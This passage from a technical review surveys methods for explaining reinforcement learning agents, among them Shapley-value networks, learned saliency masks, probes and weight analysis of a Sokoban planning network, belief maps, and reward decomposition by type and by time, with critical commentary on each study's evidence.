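FastSVERL, which Beechey and Şimşek introduced in 2025, trains two networks to avoid this calculation. The first estimates the rows of the table. Its input is a state with a special value in place of the hidden features, and its training target is the agent's actual probability of taking the action. States that differ only in their hidden features become the same input, so the network gives them the same output, and the average of their targets minimizes the squared error. With the key hidden in B, the targets for moving right are 0 and 1, so the best output is 0.5, as in the table.

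The second network outputs a credit for each feature. It is trained on random sets of features $C$ to reduce the squared gap between the sum of their credits and $v(C) - v(\emptyset)$, the change in probability from knowing those features. A final correction splits any remainder equally among the features. If the network gave the cell 0.2 and the key 0.26 in B, the total would be 0.04 short of 0.5, so each would get another 0.02. Once trained, the network can explain a new state in a single pass.

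Beechey and Şimşek measured accuracy in a version of Mastermind with two guesses at a two-letter code, where each state has eight features. The mean squared error fell below 0.01, which is a fairly loose bound for a probability because an error of 0.01 would mean a typical miss of 0.1. Errors in the first network also carried over to the second. A variant removes the first network and trains the second on one randomly chosen state that matches the known features. This target is noisy but correct on average. The variant halved the training time and was as accurate as training on exact values.

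### Explaining an agent from its replay buffer

FastSVERL needs states in the proportions in which the current policy visits them. If the agent can no longer act, or acting is costly, the states have to come from the replay buffer, which older policies filled. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of records from the buffer, each with a state, the action taken and the probability that the policy of the time gave that action.
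2. Compute the explanation network's loss $\ell$ for each state.
3. Multiply each loss by the current policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the old policy's.
4. Divide the weights by their total over the batch, and update the network.

Without the last step, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} \approx \mathbb{E}_{(s_t,a_t)\sim\mathcal{B}}\left[\frac{\pi(s_t,a_t)}{\pi_t(s_t,a_t)}\;\ell(s_t)\right]$$

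where $\mathcal{B}$ is the buffer and $\pi_t$ is the policy that made the record. The exact weight would be how often the current policy visits the state, divided by how often the state appears in the buffer. These frequencies are usually unknown, so Beechey and Şimşek use the ratio of action probabilities instead.

That ratio corrects the mix of actions within a state. In the earlier example, the weights in E are 3 for moving up, 0.4 each for left and down, and 0.2 for right. With these weights, the records from E count as if the robot had gone up three quarters of the time, as it does under the current policy. The correction is useful when a loss depends on the result of the action, as a critic's does.

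However, the loss in FastSVERL depends only on the state, and the ratio does not correct how often each state appears. The early policy chose each direction equally often, so the average weight in E is (3 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2) / 4 = 1, and E as a whole counts as much as before. The same is true of any state where the old policy could have taken every action the current one takes. If nine out of ten visits to B in the buffer were without the key, the weighted data will on average have the same proportion, and the key will still get too much credit.

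One of Beechey and Şimşek's experiments, in a small grid world, is consistent with this calculation. Weights without the fourth step gave worse results than no weights, as expected if they added noise without changing the average. Weights with the fourth step gave the best results obtained from buffer data. That step is meant to reduce noise, but reducing noise alone could at most make weighting as good as no weighting, so it is unclear why weighting did better. Limiting the weights to a range around 1, another common way to reduce noise, made the results worse.

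In Mastermind, weighting the buffer data lowered the error, though not to the level of fresh data. Weighting had the same effect when the explanations covered the critic's predictions instead of the agent's actions. Training FastSVERL alongside a learning agent uses the same weighting.

Coverage matters because no weight can make up for a state missing from the buffer. If the buffer has no visit to B with the key, the first network is never trained on a case in which the robot moves right from B. It will learn that the probability of moving right from B is 0 when the key is hidden, and its output for B with the key will not be based on any data from that state. Beechey and Şimşek suggest gathering extra experience near the end of training, when the policy is close to its final form.

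To explain outcomes, FastSVERL estimates the return of an agent that has only partial information in one state and acts normally everywhere else. Learning this from the agent's stored experience took fewer updates than from newly collected data. This works only if the stored experience covers the states that such an agent would reach.

### Larger games

Beechey and Şimşek also trained FastSVERL on versions of Mastermind with a four-letter code and a three-letter alphabet. The table gives the average number of updates before training settled, over ten runs.

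| Guesses allowed | Features | States (at least) | Updates, first network | Updates, second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 43 million | 1.10 million | 0.73 million |
| 5 | 30 | 3.5 billion | 1.29 million | 0.78 million |
| 6 | 36 | 280 billion | 1.18 million | 0.71 million |

The number of updates hardly changed as the Mastermind game grew. In a separate set of grid worlds, it rose with the number of states, but adding features made little difference. Mastermind may not have shown the same rise because a trained agent reaches only a small share of the possible states. The runs show that training settles at this scale, but not that the explanations are right, since nobody can compute the exact values needed to check them.

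In one explanation, the agent had guessed AACA, CCCC, CBCC and BCCC, and was about to guess CCCB. FastSVERL credited the second, third and fourth guesses and gave the first a neutral influence. Beechey and Şimşek found this sensible because they considered the first guess redundant by then. But the other three guesses leave two possible codes, CCBC and CCCB. Only the clue from the first guess, that its C was in the right place, rules out CCBC. The agent may have ignored that clue or encoded it in its later guesses, or the credit may be wrong.

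### Learning which pixels to keep

Shapley values need a manageable list of features, and a screen has too many pixels. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, return to saliency maps but train a network to draw them. Their system, VisionMask, produces one mask for each action. A mask keeps some pixels and replaces the rest with background. Training runs the masked screens through the agent, whose own network stays fixed, and adjusts the masks in three ways:

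- The screen seen through the chosen action's mask should lead the agent to that action, and should give it a higher score than the screens seen through other actions' masks do.
- The rest of the screen should leave the agent indifferent between actions.
- A penalty on the size of the masks stops them from keeping everything.

These explanations are contrastive because they compare actions. They are still how-explanations, since they show which pixels favour one action over another but not what either action would achieve.

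Zuo and colleagues measured how often an agent chose the same action when it saw only the parts of its input that a map highlighted. They compared VisionMask with five other methods, including the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues and Explainer, an earlier network that draws masks for image classifiers.

| Game or simulator | Blurring | Explainer | VisionMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros | 16.9% | 92.2% | 95.9% |
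| Enduro | 27.4% | 90.2% | 98.7% |
| Seaquest | 44.6% | 95.3% | 99.6% |
| MsPacman | 46.1% | 97.6% | 98.7% |
| VizDoom | 75.2% | 84.2% | 87.8% |
| Highway driving | 92.7% | 95.0% | 98.1% |

The low scores for blurring show that patches which matter individually may not be enough, together, to reproduce the action. The test favours VisionMask, though, because VisionMask is trained to do nearly the same thing. Explainer is a fairer comparison, and VisionMask leads it by 1.1 to 8.5 percentage points. Zuo and colleagues attribute this lead to the contrast between actions, but they tested the effect of removing other parts of the training loss and not the contrast. The two systems also differ in how they limit mask size.

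In a second measure, they deleted pixels in order of importance and tracked how fast the probability of the action fell. VisionMask did best in five of the six environments, often by a small margin. They also erased single objects that VisionMask had highlighted. When they erased a piranha plant, the Mario agent jumped right instead of moving left, which is better evidence than the map alone that the plant had affected the choice. They also showed nine explained decisions to 63 people and asked whether the maps helped them understand the agent. More than 89% found the maps helpful, but the study did not test whether they understood the agent correctly.

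### Credit for features without names

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) reduces the screen to 16 numbers, taken from the part of the agent's network that processes images, and uses SHAP to estimate how much each contributes to the agent's choices. It separately trains a surrogate, such as a decision tree, to imitate the agent. The Shapley values help people interpret the surrogate but are not used to train it.

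The 16 numbers have no agreed meaning, which limits what the credit can explain. A rule in the MsPacman tree tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, and nobody can say what that means on the screen. LunarLander, a simulated landing task, has physical inputs such as speed and angle, so ReShap uses them directly. Vertical speed got the most credit for all three agents in that task, which makes sense for a craft that has to land softly.

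Qian and colleagues compared the surrogates' returns with those of the agents they imitated, which they had trained with the algorithms DQN and PPO. (A third algorithm, A2C, produced Atari agents that always chose the same action, so any surrogate could match them.)

| Agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
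| MsPacman, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1471.0% |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |

Linear regression did badly because it predicts an action's number and rounds it. If a state could call for action 4 or action 6, it may output 5, which can be an unrelated move. A surrogate can also earn a high return without explaining the agent well. For the DQN agent in LunarLander, logistic regression earned almost twice the agent's return but chose the same action in only 73% of states, while the tree agreed in 78% and earned less than half the agent's return. The trees that Qian and colleagues print are shortened to three levels, so they don't show the full policies that earned the reported returns.

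They also asked 50 people to work out which action the MsPacman tree would choose in four states and to rate their trust in it. The questions gave values in the thousands for features 2, 4 and 12. These do not appear to match the printed tree, where the worked example tests features 13, 7 and 11 against thresholds of about 20 or less. All participants used the same kind of explanation, so the study cannot show whether the tree helped more than another explanation or none.

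## What happens inside the agent's network

Knowing which inputs affect an action doesn't explain how the network gets from those inputs to the action. A saliency map might show that a box on the screen affects an agent's next move, but not whether the network has computed where the box should go. To find that out, researchers examine the network's activations, the numbers its units output as it processes an input.

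### Reading a concept and testing whether it matters

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether an agent plans ahead. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as its input, to read a concept such as where the agent will go.
2. Watch how the reading changes while the network computes, to see whether it develops as a plan would.
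3. Alter the activations so that the probe reads something else, and check whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.

Their probes are linear. Each possible answer $k$ has a vector of weights $w_k$, and the probe takes its dot product with the activations $g$ to get a score, $w_k \cdot g$. The probe picks the answer with the highest score. Such a simple classifier can compute little itself, so if it succeeds, the information must already be in the activations in a fairly direct form.

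The third step is necessary because a network can carry information it does not use. One of the robots described earlier reaches the key through D and always moves right from B, whatever its key signal is. Its network may still pass the signal to its inner units, where a probe could read it perfectly. But changing those units would not change the move.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found large gaps of this kind in an agent that plays a box-pushing puzzle. They scored probes by F1, which is high only if a probe finds most true cases and raises few false alarms. A probe that predicted which box the agent would push next had an F1 of 74%, but altering the activations to indicate another box had the intended effect in only 5.5% of cases. A probe that predicted the direction in which boxes would move had an F1 of 86%,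 and altering the activations to indicate another direction worked in 49% of cases.

### An agent without a built-in planner

Both studies use the puzzle game Sokoban, in which the player must push four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable.

Bush and colleagues studied a model-free agent, meaning one without an explicit model of the game. Some agents use such a model to simulate moves before choosing one. The agent's design, called DRC, dates from 2019. Its network has three layers, each holding 32 numbers for every square of the board. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move and carries its activations over to the next move.

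The agent solved 97.3% of new levels drawn from the same set as its training levels. A network might play well by following many rules of thumb, so good play alone does not show that it plans. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and acts on the result.

The agent learned over 250 million steps with IMPALA, the system for which Espeholt and colleagues designed the V-trace correction. Its training data came from slightly older versions of its policy, so the training was only mildly off-policy. The results do not show whether an agent trained from a large replay buffer would develop the same internal mechanisms.

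An old buffer would also be a poor source of data for the probes, because the correct answer for a probe depends on what the agent does later in the episode, and those later steps may come from an older policy. Bush and colleagues ran the finished agent for 3,000 new episodes to train the probes and 1,000 to test them. They also collected new episodes and trained new probes for each earlier version of the agent they examined.

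### A plan laid out on the board

Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would store its plan square by square, and probed for two concepts:

- **Agent approach direction:** whether the agent will step onto this square again and, if so, which way it will be moving when it next does.
- **Box push direction:** whether the agent will push a box off this square and, if so, which way the next one will go.

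Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. Each probe received only one layer's 32 activations for one square, so it had 5 × 32 = 160 weights. Its F1, averaged over the five values, was 0.80 to 0.86 for the agent's moves, depending on the layer, and 0.87 to 0.93 for box pushes. Probes that received the contents of the square instead of the activations scored only 0.23 and 0.25.

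The team also tested the alternative that the agent stores a list of moves, such as "left, left, up". Probes trained to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead did only slightly better with a whole layer of activations than with the raw board. The plan therefore seems to be more like a map with arrows than a list of moves.

Reading every square after each pass through the layers shows how the map develops. Chains of arrows, often several at once, grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they meet. This resembles bidirectional search, a planning method that saves work because each search covers only part of the distance.

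The arrows also change when a plan would fail. In one level, they first led a box down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the agent from reaching another box and target. A few passes later, they showed a longer route. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the arrows switched to another route. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the arrows changed in only some levels. The researchers chose these examples from specially built levels, so the examples show that such revisions happen but not how often.

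The effect of extra thinking time is easier to measure. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave the network 15 more passes, and the probes' average F1 rose over these passes. They also built levels in which the nearest target lies at the mouth of a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no extra steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two at 10 squares and three at 14. We would expect this if a chain of arrows has to grow backwards from the far end before the first push.

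In Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 study, six extra steps raised a similar agent's success rate by 4.7%. That agent also sometimes gave itself more time by walking in circles before a move it could not undo. Its plan changed 60% faster while it circled than at other times.

### Writing a different plan into the network

To test whether the agent acts on the map, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long path to the boxes. Left alone, the agent takes the short path. The researchers altered one layer's activations in two places:

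- On every square of the short path, they added the probe's vector for "never" at each step.
- On the first square of the long path, they added the vector for the direction of travel, such as "down", until the agent stepped there.

The change to a square is simply

$$g' = g + w_k$$

For example, suppose a square has two numbers, (2, 0.5), instead of 32. Let the vector for "never" be (1, −0.5) and the one for "down" be (−0.5, 2). The probe's scores are 1.75 for "never" and 0 for "down", so its output is "never", meaning that the agent will not come this way. Adding the vector for "down" changes the activations to (1.5, 2.5). The scores become 0.25 for "never" and 4.25 for "down", so the output changes to "down".

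The edit is mathematically certain to change the probe's reading, so the test is what the agent does next. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the arrows ran along the long path four steps later, including through squares that nobody had edited, and the agent followed them. They repeated the experiment on levels in which a box could take a short or a long route to its target. The table gives the share of 200 levels of each type that the agent solved by the longer route, averaged over five sets of probes. For comparison, they used random vectors of similar size.

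| Layer altered | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between sets. With only two routes available, anything that disrupts the short one may send the agent down the other. This objection applies less to another experiment, in which Bush and colleagues took 200 corridor levels that the agent could not solve without extra thinking time. They wrote in the step it would have found with more time, such as pushing the first box out of the way, and the agent then solved levels it would otherwise have failed. The success of these edits depended on the layer. In layer 2, editing the agent's path worked well,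 but editing the box's route did no better than random vectors.

### How the weights build the plan

Probes show that a plan is present but not how the network makes it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced this process in the weights of a DRC agent, also trained with V-trace. Its three layers have 96 channels in all, each holding one number per square. They inspected every channel by hand and could read most of them without a probe. One channel, for example, is active on the squares from which the agent will push a box down.

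Fifty-nine of the network's channels are called path channels. Of these, 20 hold the routes of boxes, 10 hold the agent's own path, and 29 combine several directions. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover later ones. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, the second push stays in a long-term channel until the first is over. Other channels pick out the next move from the finished plan.

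Suppose a box stands on square 1 of a row and its target is square 5. The plan needs "push right" on squares 1 to 4. The network first activates the channel for "right" at the box's square, 1, and at the square before the target, 4. Plan extension kernels, small grids of weights that the network applies at every square, then spread the activation forward from 1 to 2 and backward from 4 to 3, joining the two halves of the plan. Weaker kernels pass activation between channels for different directions, which lets a route turn when it cannot go straight.

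Walls produce negative activations. When a route hits a dead end, the same kernels spread these activations back along it and erase it, so that another route can grow. Where two directions compete on one square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested each part of this account by changing the network:

- **Memory:** Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, and erasing a random 37 of the path channels cut it by 41.3%.
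- **Dead ends:** Making the negative activations at walls positive should stop the erasing. It did so in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. In one level, the plan then ran straight through a wall.
- **Competition:** In a level with two equally good routes, removing the weights between the channels for "down" and "right" left both routes active.
- **Range:** On large boards, the activations faded before the two halves of a route could meet. Multiplying the weights that maintain and update the plan by 1.2 let the agent solve a zigzag level at sizes up to 25 by 25, where it had failed above 15 by 15.

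The last result is especially good evidence, because the researchers used the account to identify which weights to strengthen to repair a failure. They also found path channels and extension kernels in four more agents trained from different random starting points.

Directly editing path channels changed the agent's next move as intended more often than editing through the 2024 probes. For channels that hold the agent's own path, the rate was 53.2%, compared with 20.7% for the probe. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that were only correlated with the plan. An edit may therefore fail because it was poorly made, even if the network uses the concept.

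### How far the account reaches

This analysis took a great deal of work, even though the network has only about 1.3 million parameters, and it is incomplete. Of the 96 channels, 21 have no clear meaning. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes the chosen route.

AI systems may be able to do some of this work. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a team of language-model agents the trained Sokoban player and asked them to investigate whether it plans, without using the web. On average, the team recovered 75.8% of Bush and colleagues' findings. It was better at reading concepts than at altering them, and it missed the bidirectional search. The models were released after the original study, so their training data may have included its findings.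 But other research systems built on some of the same models recovered less than 20%, so memory alone probably does not explain the result.

There is less evidence beyond this design and this game. Bush and colleagues found similar signs of planning in two DRC agents of other shapes and in a network that carries nothing over between moves, and they began tests in a simplified Pac-Man. These are all grid games, and the networks process the board square by square, which makes a map of arrows easy to store and find. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of network, with 512 memory units and no built-in map. It controlled an agent, trained on-policy, that searches for food and water while avoiding predators. They trained decoders to read the agent's past and future positions from its memory, and trained some versions of the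 agent to report their own position. They describe its behaviour as planning-like because it explored widely and later returned directly to useful places. However, decoding a future position matches only the first step of Bush and colleagues' method.

Probes are also limited to concepts that someone has thought to look for. They can provide evidence against a guess, as they did with the list-of-moves idea, but a linear probe may also fail because the network stores the concept in a more complicated form. Reading the network's channels directly requires no probe, but people still have to recognise what each channel means.

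The two teams also describe the agent's planning differently. Bush and colleagues interpret the agent's abandonment of routes that would fail as a form of evaluation. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a stored value for each plan and found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not compare complete plans and pick the best. The competition between channels that they later found fits both descriptions, because it removes blocked routes and settles conflicts but does not add up the rewards each route would bring.

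The plan is primarily a how-explanation, because altering it changes the action. It is also part of a why-explanation, because it includes an expected outcome: the agent steps left now to get behind a box that it will push to a certain target. The plan does not show why that outcome is worth reaching, and guessing the reason from the reward can be misleading. Each move reduced the agent's reward by 0.1 during training, but the network does not count moves when it chooses a route. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by writing two unfinished routes into the network, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares from completion. The agent chose the longer one. Short routes usually win because their two halves meet sooner, and training favoured this mechanism because it saves moves.

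## Explanations from what the agent expects to happen

A Q-value adds up all the rewards an agent expects, so it doesn't show which rewards those are, when they will come or which states they depend on. When the robot stands in A without the key, moving right and moving down both have a Q-value of 4.58, even though one move leads to the key through B and the other through D.

Researchers have split Q-values by future state, by type of reward and by time. The table splits the robot's Q-value of 4.58 in each of these ways, with every amount discounted.

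| Split | Moving right from A | Moving down from A |
|---|---|---|
| By future state | −1 in A, −0.9 in B, −0.81 in E, 7.29 in B with the key | −1 in A, −0.9 in D, −0.81 in E, 7.29 in B with the key |
| By type of reward | −2.71 for moves, 7.29 for the exit | −2.71 for moves, 7.29 for the exit |
| By time | −1, −0.9, −0.81, 7.29 | −1, −0.9, −0.81, 7.29 |

Only the split by state distinguishes these two routes. The other two splits are more useful when actions differ in their penalties or in how soon they bring reward. An agent can learn any of the three with a Q-learning update that handles a list of numbers instead of one. The update is still off-policy, so the agent can learn the split from the same replay buffer as its Q-values.

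### Splitting by future state

Yau and colleagues call their map of expected future states a belief map. For an agent in state $s$ about to take action $a$, the map $\mathbf{H}(s,a)$ has an entry for every pair of a state and an action. The entry is the number of times the agent expects to take that action in that state from now on, with later times discounted. After each step to a new state $s'$, the agent updates the map along with its Q-values:

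$$\mathbf{H}(s,a) \leftarrow \mathbf{H}(s,a) + \alpha\big(\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma\,\mathbf{H}(s',a^*) - \mathbf{H}(s,a)\big), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ is a list with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. The formula is the Q-learning update with this list in place of the reward.

In the earlier example of Q-learning, one update raised the estimate for going up from E from 2 to 3.2. Suppose that before this update, the map for going up from E has 0.5 for that move and 0.25 for moving right from B with the key. The rewards for these moves are −1 and 10, so the map accounts for a Q-value of −0.5 + 2.5 = 2. Suppose also that the map for moving right from B with the key has 0.6 for that move, which accounts for the estimate of 6 there. With a learning rate of 0.5, the two entries for going up from E become

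- 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75
- 0.25 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.6 − 0.25) = 0.395

The map now accounts for −0.75 + 3.95 = 3.2, which is exactly the new Q-value.

Yau and colleagues proved that the map and the Q-values always match in this way if both are tables that start at zero. At the start, both sides are 0. If they match before an update, then multiplying every entry of the new map by its reward and adding up gives

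$$(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big)$$

which is the new Q-value. The proof requires each state and action to have a fixed reward. In blackjack the same decision can win or lose, so the researchers added separate end states for going bust, winning, drawing and losing.

The proof fails for deep networks. Its first step is false because two networks with random starting weights give outputs that don't match. The second step also fails because training on one state changes the outputs for other states, by different amounts in the two networks. Yau and colleagues instead relied on both networks eventually learning accurate values. For a deep agent that drove a simulated taxi, the maps were fuzzier than those from a table but suggested similar routes. The researchers warn that a map from a deep network could misrepresent an agent's intention.

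Belief maps also grow quickly. In a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart, Yau and colleagues divided the possible states into 162 bins. The belief network needed 648 outputs, compared with 2 for the Q-network. For larger problems, they suggest replacing states with concepts, so that a chess program could explain a move as leading to a pinned knight.

The maps are most informative when the agent is wrong. For example, Yau and colleagues examined their overcautious blackjack agent when it held a hand worth 7 against a dealer's 5. Drawing is safe there because no single card can take 7 past 21, but the agent's map gave going bust much more weight than a well-trained agent's map did. The predicted busts could come only from further draws, so the agent's error was in what it expected later in the hand.

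### Recovering the map after training

Yau and colleagues argue that an agent has to learn its belief map during training, because nobody can work it out afterwards from the Q-values. Their proof uses a small example with two equally good routes. From the start, the agent can go up to state 1 or down to state 2, with no reward for either move. It then moves once more:

| State | Reward for going up | Reward for going down |
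|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |

Without discounting, both first moves have a Q-value of 2, so the start has a value of 2. Someone who sees only this value cannot tell which route the agent will take.

Yau and colleagues conclude that no post hoc method can produce explanations of this kind, but the example supports this only for an analyst who sees nothing but the value of the start. An analyst who has the whole table of Q-values and knows where each move leads can see that the agent will go up from state 1 and down from state 2. The agent's policy shows which way it goes first.

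An analyst who has the policy and a simulator can also estimate expected visits in games of chance. The analyst forces the first action, lets the agent play on, and averages its discounted visits to each state over many runs. This average approaches the policy's true expected visits as the number of runs grows. A belief map approaches the same values if it is a table and the agent's training experience was plentiful and representative.

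Simulation cannot reveal an agent's mistaken expectations, however, such as the blackjack agent's overestimate of its risk of going bust. An analyst who still had the agent's replay buffer could do better. If a table of Q-values has fully converged on a fixed buffer, running the belief-map update to convergence on the same buffer will produce a map that matches the Q-values, mistakes included. But an agent that keeps learning usually overwrites its old experience, so its Q-values may depend on records that no longer exist. Learning the map during training avoids this problem.

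A policy can reveal more than a value does. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that the policy of a sufficiently capable agent determines an approximate model of its environment. Their agent takes a goal as an input, and the goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals. An analyst gives the agent a choice between two goals and watches which one it pursues, which indicates which is more likely to succeed. Enough choices of this kind pin down the probability $P$ that an action leads to a given state, with an error of at most

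$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $\delta$ is the largest share by which the agent's success rate falls short of the best possible. For example, if $P$ is 0.5 and the agent is optimal at sequences of up to 51 sub-goals, the error is at most 0.1. By contrast, the policy of an agent that is optimal only at goals it can reach in one step reveals nothing about these probabilities.

This result is consistent with the two-route example because the agent there has one fixed reward, so an analyst cannot learn about its environment by giving it other goals. The formula also measures how far the recovered model is from the true environment, so it applies to agents that are good at their tasks, although explanations are often most needed for agents that perform poorly.

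### Splitting by type of reward

Designers often build a reward by adding up several parts, such as the robot's rewards for moves, the exit and the pit. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, keep these parts separate during training. If $R_c$ is the reward of type $c$, then

$$R(s,a) = \sum_c R_c(s,a) \qquad\text{and}\qquad Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

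One way to explain why an agent prefers one action to another is to subtract the parts of one action's Q-value from the corresponding parts of the other's. The table shows this subtraction for the robot in E.

| Type | Going up from E | Going right from E | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Pit | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| Moves | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | 8 | −10 | 18 |

The robot goes up both to reach the exit and to avoid the pit, and these reasons outweigh the penalty for an extra move. Juozapaitis and colleagues show the differences as bars and define a "minimal sufficient explanation" that keeps only the bars needed to justify the choice. They were also testing the bars on non-experts.

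The parts are useful only if they describe the same behaviour. The simplest way to learn them is to run Q-learning separately for each type, as a 2017 method called HRA does. Its target for each part is

$$r_c + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_c(s',a')$$

Training each part separately causes a problem because each part has its own best action. Based on moves alone, the robot should fall into the pit, since this ends the episode and the −10 counts under another reward type. Separate training therefore gives moves a value of −1 − 0.9 = −1.9 from A, although the moves on the route to the exit have a value of −2.71. The exit keeps its value of 7.29. The parts now add up to 5.39, which is more than any policy can achieve, because the value for moves is based on falling into the pit and the value for the exit is based on reaching it.

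The robot would still choose well with these numbers, but an HRA agent in Juozapaitis and colleagues' experiments did not. In a grid world with gold and treasure, it stood directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall until time ran out. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode. The parts showed that the agent expected to get the treasure whichever way it moved, plus some gold if it did anything other than take the treasure. The gold part was based on a trip to the gold that the agent never made.

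Another method updates every part with SARSA, so all the parts use the agent's actual next action and agree with one another. However, they also reflect the random moves the agent makes to explore, which developers usually switch off when they deploy it. Exploring less during training doesn't solve this, because an explanation that compares actions needs accurate values for actions the agent rarely chooses.

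Juozapaitis and colleagues' solution, which they adapted from work on teams of agents, is to choose the next action by the total and use it for every part:

$$a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s',a'), \qquad Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\big(r_c + \gamma\,Q_c(s',a^+) - Q_c(s,a)\big)$$

In E, going up has the highest total value, so the value for moves now includes the penalty for going up and, starting from A, converges to −2.71.

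Summing this update over all types gives ordinary Q-learning. The total therefore converges to the optimal Q-values under the usual conditions: the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. Showing that the parts converge takes a further argument, because early in training a change in $a^+$ can move a part away from its correct value. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that this stops happening after a finite number of updates, and that each part converges to its true value under the optimal policy. Intuitively, once the totals are accurate enough, the best action stops changing, and learning each part only requires evaluating a fixed policy.

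Ties complicate this result. If one route brings 2 points of gold and another brings 2 points of silver, both are optimal, and there is no single correct split between gold and silver. The action with the highest estimated total could keep switching between the two routes.

The method is off-policy, so it works with a replay buffer as long as each record lists the rewards by type. In the grid world, a version based on DQN learned parts that were almost exactly right, while HRA's were far off. The researchers also trained an agent on LunarLander, where the reward includes shaping rewards, small bonuses and penalties that guide learning. The bars showed that the agent's choices close to the landing pad depended almost entirely on the shaping rewards for speed and distance. The researchers had expected them to depend mostly on the penalty for crashing.

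Splitting the reward also exposed a training error. The HRA agent in LunarLander had large positive values for types of reward that can only be negative, such as the penalty for speed. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to the optimizer, which produced small positive values early in training that later updates amplified. The error would have been hard to notice in the total value, which can be positive or negative.

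### Splitting by time

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. At a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. These numbers are close, but the rewards behind them arrive at different times:

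| Steps from now | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

Both routes bring 4 points in all. The drone prefers to go down only because most of the coins come sooner than the chest.

Their method, Temporal Reward Decomposition, changes the network so that it outputs $N+1$ numbers for each action instead of one:

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}[r_0],\;\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[r_1],\;\; \dots,\;\; \gamma^{N-1}\,\mathbb{E}[r_{N-1}],\;\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i \ge N} \gamma^i r_i\Big]\Big)$$

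The first $N$ are the expected rewards at each of the next $N$ steps, and the last covers everything after that. They add up to the Q-value, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. The agent still chooses the action with the highest total.

The method builds each training target from the list for the best action in the next state. It discounts every entry, puts the reward the agent has just received at the front, and adds the last two entries together. Suppose $N$ is 2. In B with the key, the list for moving right is (10, 0, 0). The target for going up from E is then (−1, 9, 0), and the target for going down from B without the key is (−1, −0.9, 8.1). The last list adds up to 6.2, the Q-value of that move. Towers and colleagues also tried training only the total, but the network did not learn the correct lists, which is unsurprising because many lists have the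 same total.

In Space Invaders, the trained agent expected a reward about every 8 or 9 steps, which matches how often it can shoot an alien. Its predictions were sharp for the next two rewards and spread over several steps for later ones. In one Breakout screen, a saliency map for the next step's reward highlighted the ball, while a map for the reward 40 steps away gave more weight to the bricks. In one state of the submarine game Seaquest, the agent expected firing to bring a reward slightly sooner than waiting, and expected the same rewards from both after that. Q-values would show only that firing was slightly better.

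Since training on Atari games limits rewards to between −1 and 1, Towers and colleagues read an expected reward of 0.8 as an 80% chance of scoring. This is only approximate, because the network can output values that aren't valid probabilities, such as a prediction of 1.03 in Breakout.

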